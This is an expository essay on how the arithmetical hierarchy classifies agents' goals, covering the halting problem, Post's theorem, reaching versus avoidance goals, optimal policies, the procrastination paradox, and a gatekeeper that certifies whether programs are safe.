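# The arithmetical hierarchy of goals and what an agent can achieve in the limit

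## Goals as yes-or-no conditions and the arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies yes-or-no questions about natural numbers by how many times "there is" and "for all" must alternate in a condition that expresses the question. Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski introduced it independently in the 1940s within computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can and cannot compute. Numbers can represent programs, proofs and finite records of events, so the hierarchy also covers questions about these, including many about whether an agent has achieved its goal.

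To place a goal in the hierarchy, one first has to write it as a goal predicate: a yes-or-no condition that holds exactly when the agent has met the goal. Not every goal comes in this form. Someone who wants to be as rich as possible has no line to cross. But many instructions do. Suppose a household robot has three of them: post this letter, never break the vase, and water the plants again and again, forever. Number the steps of time 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suppose that anyone who looks at a step can see what the robot did in it. The three goals are then:

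- There is a step t at which the robot posts the letter.
- For all steps t, the robot does not break the vase at t.
- For all steps m, there is a later step t at which the robot waters the plants.

"Forever" is meant literally here. The watering goal is much easier if the robot only has to last ten years, because somebody can check ten years of steps one at a time.

An onlooker can confirm the letter goal when the letter drops into the box. One crash refutes the vase goal, but no amount of careful behaviour confirms it. Watching the plants can neither confirm nor refute the watering goal, because today's watering doesn't guarantee any later watering, and even after a thousand dry steps the robot may water them at the next one.

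### Programs that may never stop

Computability theory offers a precise replacement for the phrase "anyone can see". A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows mechanically, with as much time and memory as it needs. Given an input, it either stops with an output or runs forever. A condition is computable if some program stops on every input with the correct yes-or-no answer. For example, "Is n prime?" is computable. So is "Does program p stop on input w within t steps?", because a machine can run p on w for t steps and check whether it has stopped.

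Without the words "within t steps", the condition is that p eventually stops on w. Deciding whether this holds for a given p and w is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that the condition is not computable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the proof in a few lines.

Suppose a program D always stops and correctly outputs whether any program p halts on any input w. We can then build another program, G, that takes the text of any program n and uses D to check whether n halts on its own text. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is run on its own text, it either stops or runs forever. If it stops, D must have output no, which is wrong. If it runs forever, D must have output yes, since D always gives an answer, and that is also wrong. Therefore, D cannot exist.

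This proves that no program is right about every pair of p and w. Many programs are still right about many pairs, and the one pair on which D certainly fails was built from D itself.

A program can confirm that p halts on w by running p on w and waiting for it to stop. But no program can confirm, for every p that runs forever, that it does. If one could, a machine could alternate between running a step of that program and a step of p until either p stopped or the program reported that p never will. This would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable. In 1944, Emil Post stated the general result that a condition is computable exactly when one program can confirm it and another can confirm its negation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* recounts.

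### Building the hierarchy

Σ1 and Π1 conditions each consist of a computable check R with one quantifier in front. A condition on x is Σ1 if it has the form "there is an n such that R(x, n)", and Π1 if it has the form "for all n, R(x, n)". Halting is Σ1 because it means p stops within some number of steps. Running forever is Π1. The negation of a Σ1 condition is Π1, and vice versa, because "there is no n such that R(x, n)" is equivalent to "for all n, not R(x, n)", and "not R" is as computable as R.

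The Σ1 conditions are exactly the ones a program can confirm. The program tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when the check succeeds. The Π1 conditions are exactly the ones a program can refute, by searching in the same way for an n that fails the check.

Conditions at the next level have two quantifiers. A Σ2 condition has the form "there is an m such that for all n, R(x, m, n)", and a Π2 condition has the form "for all m there is an n such that R(x, m, n)". Watering the plants forever has the Π2 form. Quitting smoking for good has the Σ2 form, because there must be a day m such that the person doesn't smoke on any later day n. The person can relapse and still achieve this goal, as long as there is a last relapse.

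The pattern continues for any number of quantifiers. A Σn condition has n alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is", in front of a computable check. A Πn condition has the same form but starts with "for all". A condition is Δn if it can be written in both forms. Post observed that the Δ1 conditions are exactly the computable ones. The Δ2 conditions are those a program can answer by guessing, if it may change its guess finitely many times and must end on the right one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described this procedure as trial and error.

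Some quantifiers don't raise a condition's level in the hierarchy. Two of the same kind in a row count as one, because a single number can code a pair of numbers. A bounded quantifier, such as "there is a y below x", doesn't count, because a program can try every case. Adding a quantifier over an unused variable doesn't change what a condition means, so everything in Σ1 or Π1 is also in Δ2, and the same pattern holds at higher levels.

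Counting the quantifiers in a condition's definition gives only an upper limit on its level in the hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the even numbers, defined by "there is a y such that y + y = x". This looks like a Σ1 condition, but y never has to be larger than x, so the search is finite and the condition is computable.

### A single sentence has no difficulty of its own

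A level of the arithmetical hierarchy applies either to a family of questions, such as "does p halt on w?" for all p and w taken together, or to the form in which a sentence is written. It does not measure how hard a single question is.

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through these numbers and opens a safe if it finds one that is not such a sum. The conjecture is a Π1 sentence because it is true exactly when the program never opens the safe. It was still unresolved when he wrote, with no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Yet the question "is Goldbach's conjecture true?" is trivially computable. It has only one input, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, and the definition of computability doesn't require anyone to know which.

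On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, written as 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathematicians had known for decades how to write the hypothesis as a Π1 sentence, which states that an inequality a program can check holds for all n. That sentence still has its quantifier, but any theory that proves a sentence also proves that it is equivalent to 0 = 0, which has no quantifiers. The proof does not change the fact that the halting problem is undecidable.

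The form of a sentence still affects what a search can accomplish. Pérez-Acle mentions the Collatz conjecture as another open Π1 statement that could replace Goldbach's, but this seems to be a slip. The Collatz conjecture says that for every starting number there is a number of steps after which repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x by 3x + 1 reaches 1. Stated this way, it has Π2 form. A program can recognise a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture on reaching it. It may be unable to recognise a counterexample to Collatz's, because after any finite number of steps, a sequence that will grow without bound looks the same as one that hasn't reached 1 yet.

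### Reductions, complete problems and Post's theorem

Counting quantifiers gives only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Reductions can show that a problem needs all the quantifiers it has. Problem A reduces to problem B if there is a computable function f such that x satisfies A exactly when f(x) satisfies B. A program that settled B could then settle A too, by computing f(x) and checking whether it satisfies B. So if no program can settle A, none can settle B.

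A problem is complete for a level if it lies in that level and every problem of the level reduces to it. The halting problem is complete for Σ1. A Σ1 condition has the form "there is an n such that R(x, n)". For each x, we can mechanically write a program that tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first n for which R(x, n) holds. This program halts exactly when x satisfies the condition, so anyone who could decide halting could decide every Σ1 condition.

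A small change carries the construction up a level. Given "for all m there is an n such that R(x, m, n)", write a program that takes m as its input and searches for n. It halts on every input exactly when x satisfies the condition, which makes "p halts on every input" complete for Π2. Pérez-Acle uses this construction for the requirement that a program answer every request it receives. "p halts on only finitely many inputs" is complete for Σ2. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Σ2 as the level for which halting on infinitely many inputs is complete. That should be Π2, since this condition is the negation of the Σ2 one.)

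What would it take to decide such problems? Post's theorem gives the answer in terms of oracles. An oracle is an imagined device that answers every question of some fixed uncomputable kind, for example every question about whether an ordinary program halts. The theorem has two parts:

- The conditions in Σn+1 are those that a program can confirm if it may consult an oracle for a complete problem of Σn.
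- The conditions in Δn+1 are those that a program can settle with the same oracle.

The case n = 1 shows why the oracle helps. A Σ2 condition has the form "there is an m such that for all n, R(x, m, n)". We start with m = 0 and ask the halting oracle whether a program that searches for an n at which R fails ever halts. If it never halts, then R holds for all n and this single query confirms the Σ2 condition. If it does halt, we move on to m = 1, and so on.

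No single oracle can decide every problem, because Turing's argument also applies to programs with an oracle. No program that consults the halting oracle can decide which programs of its own kind halt. Deciding that takes a stronger oracle, and programs that consult the stronger oracle have an undecidable halting problem of their own, and so on without end. Every level therefore contains problems that no lower level contains.

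Δ2 is the important boundary for an agent that has to run on an ordinary computer. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), a study of an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, points out that this is the highest level an ordinary program can approach. The program's successive answers to a Δ2 question eventually become correct and stay correct, although it gives no signal when that has happened. Above Δ2, a program needs some kind of oracle to do even this.

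### Goals about programs and goals about histories

Halting is a property of a program, which is a finite text, whereas the robot's goals were about a course of events that goes on forever. In the standard description of such a course of events, which Leike and Hutter use, an agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent performs an action and then receives an observation, which may include a reward. The sequence of actions and observations is called the history. It is finite at any point in the interaction and infinite when complete.

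Kleene's classification extends to conditions on infinite sequences. The quantifiers still range over numbers, but the computable check can now inspect a finite part of the history. A Σ1 goal has the form "there is a t such that the first t cycles pass the check". If a history meets the goal, it has some finite beginning whose every continuation also meets the goal. For example, once the agent has posted a letter, nothing it does later can change the fact that it posted it. If a history fails a Π1 goal, it has some finite beginning whose every continuation also fails. For example, once the agent has broken a vase, it has failed the goal of never breaking it, whatever it does later.

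A goal that is both Σ1 and Π1 is always settled, as met or failed, after finitely many steps. If each cycle allows only finitely many possible actions and observations, one can give in advance a number of steps by which it will be settled. "Post the letter within a hundred steps" is a goal of this kind.

The table gives an example of each sort for the levels that matter most.

| Level | Form | Question about programs | Goal for a history |
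|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an n | p halts on w | post the letter at some time |
| Π1 | for all n | p never halts on w | never break the vase |
| Δ2 | both Σ2 and Π2 | p halts on w and q never does | post the letter and never break the vase |
| Σ2 | there is an m such that for all n | p halts on only finitely many inputs | quit smoking for good |
| Π2 | for all m there is an n | p halts on every input | water the plants again and again |

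In the column on programs, the examples for Σ1, Π1, Σ2 and Π2 are complete for their levels. Δ2 has no complete problem, so its example is merely a problem that lies in neither Σ1 nor Π1.

The two columns have the same quantifiers but different obstacles. Someone who has a program's text and input has everything that determines what it will do, but lacks a way to compute the answer. Pérez-Acle makes this point about his gatekeeper, which knows the rules, may read the code and may take as long as it likes. For someone watching a history, the computation is easy, since a glance shows whether the vase is in pieces, but the future hasn't happened yet. A halting oracle would tell the gatekeeper at once whether a program will ever open the safe, but it would be useless to someone watching a robot of unknown design in a house full of unpredictable people.

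The two kinds of goal coincide in one case, when the robot and its world both run known programs with no chance involved. The code then determines the entire history, so "never break the vase" becomes a question about the code, with the same quantifier in front.

### Four questions about a goal

A goal's level in the hierarchy is not enough on its own to determine whether an agent can achieve it. At least four questions matter, and the same goal can have a favorable answer to one and an unfavorable answer to another.

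A goal's level in the hierarchy bears most directly on whether anyone can recognise success, which has little to do with how difficult success is. A robot that never leaves its charging station perfectly achieves the goal of never breaking the vase, but an onlooker can't confirm this at any point.

A best plan may not exist, even in a very simple world. Suppose an agent can press a button only once, that pressing it at step t (from step 1 onwards) earns 1 − 1/t points, and that never pressing it earns nothing. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no plan is best. But for any ε > 0, pressing late enough earns within ε of 1, the upper limit on what a plan can earn. Such a plan is called ε-optimal. Leike and Hutter rule out cases with no best plan by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the weights on future rewards have a finite sum, and that each cycle allows only finitely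 many actions and observations. Under these conditions there is always an optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every finite history.

An optimal policy can exist even when no program can carry it out. Suppose an agent has to answer, on day k, whether the kth program in some fixed list halts. The best policy is to give the right answer every day, but no program follows it, because that program would decide the halting problem. If the quiz lasts only a hundred days, however, some program contains all the right answers, so the question becomes trivial, as it did for single sentences. Leike and Hutter face the same problem with agents that have a fixed, finite lifetime, since the optimal policy for any one lifetime is a finite table and so trivially computable. To make the question meaningful, they treat the lifetime as an input and look for one program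 that produces a good policy for all lifetimes.

Whether an agent can learn what it needs to know depends partly on what counts as learning. A demanding standard requires the agent to know at some definite moment that it has the right answer, while a weaker one lets it end up with the right answer without ever being sure. The philosopher Kevin Kelly has worked out a scale of such standards. But in some worlds, an agent can't reliably learn what it needs in time by any of them. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a place where it can meet its goal and the other to a cell with no way out. Whichever door is the right one, there is a one-line program that picks it, but an agent that doesn't know which door that is can find out only by opening one. If it opens the wrong one, it can no longer use what it learns to meet its goal.

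## Reaching a halting state: goals that can be confirmed once met

Posting a letter is an easy Σ1 goal, because the robot only has to walk to the box. Other Σ1 goals require a search. Suppose an agent has to find a program that halts in an endless list of programs. It has a rule that produces the kth program for any k, and it can run the programs, but it doesn't know in advance which ones halt.

The usual way to run an endless list of programs is dovetailing. In stage 1, the agent runs program 1 for one step. In stage 2, it runs programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, in stage 3 it runs programs 1, 2 and 3 for three steps each, and so on, restarting each program at every stage. Running the programs one at a time would fail because the agent would never get to program 2 if program 1 ran forever. Giving every program one step before any of them gets a second would also fail, because the first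 round would never end.

Here is how this goes if program 1 never halts, program 2 halts at its sixth step and program 3 halts at its fourth.

| Stage | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Total steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 steps | 2 steps | | 5 |
| 3 | 3 steps | 3 steps | 3 steps | 14 |
| 4 | 4 steps | 4 steps | halts at step 4 | 26 |

If the ith program halts at step s, the agent discovers this in stage i or stage s, whichever is later. So if any program on the list halts, the agent will find one that does.

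The search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is simpler because each even number takes a finite time to check, so the agent can go through them in order. Dovetailing is for searches in which a single check might never end, but even dovetailing can't identify a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture whose sequence grows without bound.

### When to give up

An agent that finds a halting program knows it has succeeded, and anyone who doubts this can run the program again. Before it finds one, the agent knows only that it hasn't succeeded yet. A deadline after which it could safely give up would be useful.

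No program can compute such a deadline for every list. If one could, we could give it a list that repeats a single program p forever, and dovetail until the deadline. If p hadn't halted by then, it never would, so we could decide the halting problem. Therefore, any computable rule that eventually stops every search will stop too early on some lists.

Safe deadlines do exist. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so the longest running time among those that halt is a safe deadline for all of them. But this maximum grows faster than any computable function of program length. Among two-symbol Turing machines (the simple machines that Turing used to define computation) that start on a blank tape, the longest run that halts takes 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 steps with five.

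### Forcing a goal against an opponent

Suppose an opponent is trying to stop the agent. The two take turns, each has finitely many legal moves on each turn, and a program can list the moves and check whether the agent has met its goal. Chess with checkmate as the goal is an example. Evans and Hamkins point out in *Transfinite game values in infinite chess* (2013) that checkmate can only happen after finitely many moves. The agent can force its goal if it has a strategy that reaches the goal whatever the opponent does.

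If such a strategy exists, a program can find one by minimax, a calculation that works backwards from the end of the game. For a given depth n, it does the following:

1. List every position that can arise within n moves.
2. Mark the positions where the agent has met its goal as won.
3. Going backwards, mark a position as won if it is the agent's turn and some move leads to a won position, or if it is the opponent's turn and every move does.

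If this marks the starting position as won, the agent plays the moves that keep it in won positions. Otherwise, the program tries again with n + 1.

If the agent has a winning strategy, minimax succeeds at some finite depth, because the opponent can't make the game last arbitrarily long. The proof uses König's lemma, which says that any infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point has an infinite branch (*Transfinite game values in infinite games*, 2021). The tree here contains all the ways the opponent can play against the winning strategy before the agent meets its goal. If it were infinite, it would have an infinite branch, which would be a game in which the agent follows its winning strategy and never wins. This is a contradiction, so the tree is finite, and searching to its depth is enough.

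This makes "the agent can force its goal" a Σ1 condition. It holds exactly when minimax marks the starting position as won for some n, although it seems to involve all possible strategies and replies. If there is no such n, the program searches forever. The opponent then has a strategy that keeps the agent from its goal forever, by a theorem of Gale and Stewart recounted in *Winning Criteria for Open Games* (2026). That strategy may be one that no program can follow.

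The argument fails if the opponent has infinitely many moves. Suppose the opponent names any number n and the agent wins n turns later. The agent is certain to win, but no depth chosen at the start is sure to be enough. Evans and Hamkins constructed positions like this in chess on an infinite board, where a single piece can have infinitely many moves. They give such a position the value ω, the first infinite ordinal. They also found positions of value ω², where Black first chooses how many such delays there will be.

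When players have infinitely many moves to choose from, there can also be winning strategies that no program can compute. *Searching for an analogue of ATR in the Weihrauch lattice* (2018) shows that finding a winning strategy for the player who has to reach the goal is as hard as finding the single member of a one-element closed set of infinite sequences. A solution to either problem can lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

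### One match and drying wood

Chance causes a different problem. Suppose a robot has to light a fire with its only match. The wood is drying, so a match struck at step t lights it with probability 1 − 1/t. The robot succeeds with probability 0.9 if it strikes at t = 10, 0.99 if it strikes at t = 100, and 0 if it never strikes.

As with the button in the previous section, there is no best time to strike, although any step from 1/ε onwards is ε-optimal. Choosing the time at random doesn't help, since an average of numbers below 1 is below 1.

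Example 15 of *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) is the button problem with points in place of probabilities. The problem doesn't depend on having a scale of rewards, because "light the fire at some time" is a yes-or-no goal and still has no best policy.

*How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) studies Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. With finitely many states, there is always a best policy for reaching a target, and it can use one fixed action per state. With infinitely many states, there may be no best policy. In the paper's example, an agent climbs a ladder and can turn off at any rung. The higher it climbs before turning off, the better its chance of reaching the target, and the chance gets arbitrarily close to 1 without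 ever being 1. The agent has only two options at each rung, so limiting the number of actions doesn't guarantee a best policy.

There is always a nearly best policy that needs only finitely many steps, though. Take a policy whose probability of success is within ε/2 of the upper limit. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of first reaching the target at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on. The terms up to some step n add up to within another ε/2 of the total, so the agent loses at most ε by ignoring everything after step n. (Kiefer and colleagues use this argument for worlds in which each state has finitely many successors, and then extend the result to the rest.)

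If the probabilities are computable, a program can search for such a policy by calculating the best chance of success within 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on. These numbers rise towards the upper limit. If the agent knows that the limit is 1, it can stop as soon as it finds a policy that succeeds with probability above 1 − ε. If it doesn't know the limit, it has the same problem as before. Suppose a door opens if and when program p halts, and the agent's goal is to get through it. The limit is 1 if p halts and 0 if it doesn't, and no finite search can confirm that it is 0.

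An opponent with infinitely many moves makes the agent's task harder here too. *Stochastic Reachability Games on Countably Infinite Graphs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the agent can reach its target with probability 1 whatever the opponent does. But if the agent uses only a step counter and finite memory, the opponent can make that probability as close to 0 as it likes, even if the agent randomises.

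### Why avoiding always has a best policy

A goal of the form "never do this" always has a best policy if each cycle allows only finitely many actions and observations. The argument for this, and the reason it fails for goals of reaching a state, both depend on what it means for policies to converge.

Two policies are close if they agree on all histories up to some large number of cycles. An agent has only finitely many ways to act over the first n cycles. So in any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many agree on the first cycle, infinitely many of those agree on the first two cycles, and so on. Picking one policy at each stage gives a subsequence that converges to a limit policy. Because every infinite sequence of policies has such a subsequence, the space of policies is compact.

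Let Q<sub>t</sub>(π) be the probability that policy π has avoided the forbidden action up to cycle t. This depends only on what π does in the first t cycles, so policies that are close enough have the same Q<sub>t</sub>, which makes Q<sub>t</sub> a continuous function of π. The probability Q(π) of avoiding the action forever is the infimum of Q<sub>t</sub>(π) over all t, meaning the largest number that is no greater than any of them.

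Now let v be the least upper bound of Q(π) over all policies, and take policies π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>, … that converge to a policy π while Q(π<sub>k</sub>) approaches v. For every t, Q<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>k</sub>) is at least Q(π<sub>k</sub>), so in the limit as k grows, Q<sub>t</sub>(π) is at least v. This holds for every t, so Q(π) is at least v, and therefore π is a best policy.

For reaching a goal, let P<sub>t</sub>(π) be the probability that policy π has met it by cycle t. P<sub>t</sub> is also continuous, but the probability P(π) of ever meeting the goal is the supremum of these numbers, the smallest number that is no less than any of them. So P<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>k</sub>) is at most P(π<sub>k</sub>). The proof needs the opposite inequality, so it fails. The result fails too, as the match example shows. The policies "strike at step k" converge to "never strike", because the first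 t steps of both are the same once k is greater than t. Their probabilities of success approach 1, but the limit policy succeeds with probability 0.

The assumption of finitely many actions matters for avoidance too. If an agent has to name a number n and then has an accident with probability 1/n, it has no best choice.

Kiefer and colleagues describe a simple method for avoidance when each state has finitely many successors, which is to always move to the successor from which the chance of staying safe is highest. They note that the same method fails for reaching a target because it can't guarantee progress. For example, it would make the robot with the match wait forever, because at every step the robot can still get a chance of success arbitrarily close to 1 by waiting, which is better than its chance if it strikes now.

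Wyeth and Hutter guarantee that a best policy exists by requiring the utility function, which scores whole histories, to be continuous. A utility function is continuous if, after enough cycles of any history, all the ways the history could continue have nearly the same score. A score of 1 for lighting the fire and 0 for never lighting it isn't continuous, because both scores remain possible for as long as the robot waits. Continuity isn't necessary for a best policy to exist, since a score of 1 for never breaking the vase isn't continuous either, and avoidance still has a best policy.

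### The procrastination paradox

A similar problem appears in work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants a button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same source code.

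The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it doesn't need to press it now. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

Unlike the robot with the match, this agent has a best policy, which is to press immediately. But in both cases any finite delay is harmless and an infinite delay is a total failure. This agent's mistake is to trust its future arguments, each of which depends on a later one, so none ever depends on an actual press.

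Fallenstein and Soares make this precise with an agent that departs from a default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. Here the default is to press. The argument for waiting works only if the agent's theory includes the principle that whatever the theory proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this principle for a statement also proves the statement. A theory that includes the principle for all statements therefore proves every statement, including false ones.

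If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, it doesn't prove this principle about itself. An agent that uses ZFC can't justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button. It also can't use this kind of argument to justify replacing itself with an obviously safe successor that uses ZFC, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is to give each successor a weaker theory than the last, but an agent that starts with the seventh theory in such a chain can rewrite itself only seven times.

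A more promising solution uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory assumes the next one is sound, but only for Π1 statements. In a computable world, "the AI never destroys the world" is a Π1 statement, so the agent can rely on a successor's proof of it. "The button gets pressed at some time" is Σ1, so the agent can't rely on a successor's proof of it, and the argument for waiting fails.

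No real machine has infinitely many steps in which to procrastinate. If the agent knows which step is last, it can't count on anyone pressing the button later, so it presses the button by then. I think the paradox is therefore poor evidence that a real machine would stall forever, and much better evidence against the rules of reasoning that lead to it. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that the informal argument doesn't depend on formal proofs, and that a system designed by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities instead, has almost the same problem.

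### What a deadline or discounting changes

A deadline turns "light the fire at some time" into "light the fire by step 100", which is always settled by step 100. There is now a best policy, which is to strike at step 100, and it succeeds with probability 0.99. But the best policy depends entirely on the deadline, and it may not approach a sensible policy as the deadline moves further away.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter describes an agent that can take s² days of holiday after working for s days in a row. Each day of holiday earns one point, and work earns nothing. If the agent lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 days and then take 10,000 off. As the lifetime goes to infinity, the initial period of work grows without bound, so the limit policy is to work forever, which earns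 nothing.

The better of two policies can also keep changing as the deadline gets later. In an example from *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019), one policy always takes an action that reaches the target with probability 1/2. The other repeats a cycle of three actions, which reach it with probabilities 0, 7/8 and 0. Both eventually reach the target with probability 1. With a deadline of four steps, the first policy is better, with a 15/16 chance against 7/8. With five, the second is better, with 63/64 against 31/32. The better policy keeps alternating, with occasional ties, however long the deadline.

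Discounting gives less weight to later rewards instead of cutting them off. If lighting the fire at step t is worth 0.999<sup>t</sup>, the robot should strike at step 32, when it has about a 97% chance of success. If it is worth 0.99999<sup>t</sup>, the robot should strike at step 317. In both cases, the robot accepts a greater risk of never lighting the fire in order to light it sooner, which the original goal gave it no reason to do. Hutter notes that every discount introduces a time scale.

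Discounting also changes the logical form of the goal. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount weights have a finite sum. Fallenstein and Soares show that "plan A is worth at least as much as plan B" then means that, for all T and T′, A's discounted reward up to step T plus the total weight remaining after T is at least B's discounted reward up to step T′. If the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are rational and computable, a finite calculation can check each pair T, T′. The comparison is therefore a Π1 statement, and their agent can trust its successors on statements of this kind.

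In simulations, *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) found that hyperbolic discounting can make an agent procrastinate. With this discounting, the relative value of two future rewards can change as they get closer, so an agent may plan to do something later and then change its plan when the time comes.

Discounting fails if rewards grow too quickly. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but requires a fixed amount of upkeep. The agent can either collect the utility or wait, and with an infinite horizon it waits forever and keeps maintaining the reservoir. A discount of 10% per step wouldn't help, because the reservoir's discounted value would still grow by 80% each step. The discount would have to be at least 50% per step to stop that growth.

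## Never performing a forbidden action: goals that can only be refuted

Computer scientists call goals of the form "never do this" safety properties. Leslie Lamport introduced the term in 1977, along with its counterpart, the liveness property, while working on how to prove programs correct. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" doesn't happen while a program runs (Alpern and Schneider, 1986, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*), and a liveness property requires that some good thing does happen.

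Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider had given exact definitions a year earlier, in *Defining Liveness*. A condition on infinite histories is a safety property if every history that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that meets it. Never breaking the vase is a safety property. Posting the letter (Σ1), quitting smoking for good (Σ2) and watering the plants forever (Π2) are all liveness properties, so this classification is coarser than the arithmetical hierarchy.

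Manolios and Trefler (2003) recount that Alpern and Schneider also described safety properties as closed sets, which means that if a sequence of safe histories converges, its limit is safe too. That is why avoidance has a best policy under the conditions in the previous section, while lighting a fire with one match may not have one.

The Π1 goals are the safety properties whose violations a program can recognise. Not every safety property is Π1. Suppose a robot must never press its button on day k if the kth program in a list of all programs runs forever. This is a safety property because nothing can undo a press on such a day, but no program can recognise every violation.

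### Three rules for a gatekeeper

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that has to decide from a program's code whether the program may run. He considers three rules, which he calls norms:

- Safety: the program never opens the safe.
- Confidentiality: the program receives a secret bit, and the sequence of values it publishes is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1.
- Response: the program eventually answers every request.

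He asks whether the gatekeeper could have two complete rulebooks, one covering all the permitted programs and one covering all the forbidden ones. Every program a rulebook covers must have a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a checker can verify in finite time, but there is no limit on how long it may take to find. The conditions with such certificates are exactly the Σ1 conditions.

| Rule | Level of compliance | Can a program confirm every violation? | Can a program confirm every case of compliance? |
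|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Π1 | yes | no |
| Confidentiality | Π2 | no | no |
| Response | Π2 | no | no |

If a program opens the safe, the certificate is the number of steps it takes to do so. The checker runs the program for that many steps and confirms that it has opened the safe.

Not every safe program has a certificate. Given any program p and input w, we can write a new program that simulates p on w and opens the safe if the simulation stops. The new program is safe exactly when p runs forever on w. If every safe program had a certificate, we could search for certificates and confirm that p runs forever on w whenever it does, and we have seen that this is impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues.

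Confidentiality is harder because a missing output is ambiguous. If a program has published 5 with one secret and 6 with the other, it has leaked the secret, and the two outputs are a certificate of the leak. But if it has published 5 with one secret and nothing yet with the other, it may be leaking or the second run may just be slower, so some leaks have no certificate.

A similar argument applies to any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others. The rule must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Whichever it does, no program can confirm every case on that side, because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still do something that puts it on the other side.

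### Testing for a limited time

A gatekeeper can decide whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it for T steps in a sandbox, where it can do no harm. Could the gatekeeper get the answer faster by reading the code?

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do much better on every program. Suppose a checker D is always right about whether a program opens the safe within T steps. Consider a program d that runs D on d's own code, opens the safe if D outputs "permitted", and stops if D outputs "forbidden". If D finishes early enough for d to act within T steps, its answer is wrong either way. So D must take about T steps on this program, apart from the overhead of simulation. The program is short, since it only needs to contain D and the number T.

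The lower bound matters even though real computers are finite, which makes every question about them decidable. A machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. If it hasn't opened the safe after 2<sup>m</sup> steps, it has repeated a state and will never open it. With 100 bits, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. By the lower bound, every checker that is always right needs a number of steps on this scale for some programs of about this size.

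These are worst cases. To see how often tests fail on ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe almost immediately. An 8-step test wrongly permitted none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For the longest programs, the error rate fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

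He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". The simulations support this for random programs of this kind, but he excluded programs whose true status his methods couldn't establish, and these are the ones most likely to cause trouble. People also don't write programs at random. His program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is short and ordinary, and it passed every test up to a million steps, as it would have to if the conjecture is true. He also tested a program that opens the safe if it finds a square of at least one million, and it opened the safe at step 1,001.

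Lengthening the confidentiality test beyond 64 steps didn't eliminate its errors. It still wrongly forbade between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle examined the 5,434 programs that the 4,096-step test wrongly forbade. All of them publish the same endless sequence with both secrets but at different speeds, so one run is ahead whenever the test stops. A more lenient test could compare the two sequences only up to the length of the shorter one. It would permit these programs, but it would also permit a program that publishes 5 with one secret and nothing with the other.

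### Proofs as certificates

A proof can confirm that a program never performs a forbidden action, even though watching the program run can't. Suppose opening a safe is forbidden, and a program starts at 0, repeatedly adds 2, and opens the safe if it ever reaches an odd number. The program runs forever, so no test covers all its steps. But 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so the program never reaches an odd number and never opens the safe. This proof covers infinitely many steps because it relies on a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

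In a formal system such as ZFC, a proof is a finite text that a program can check line by line, so it is a certificate in Pérez-Acle's sense. A program can also search for a proof by going through all finite texts in order of length.

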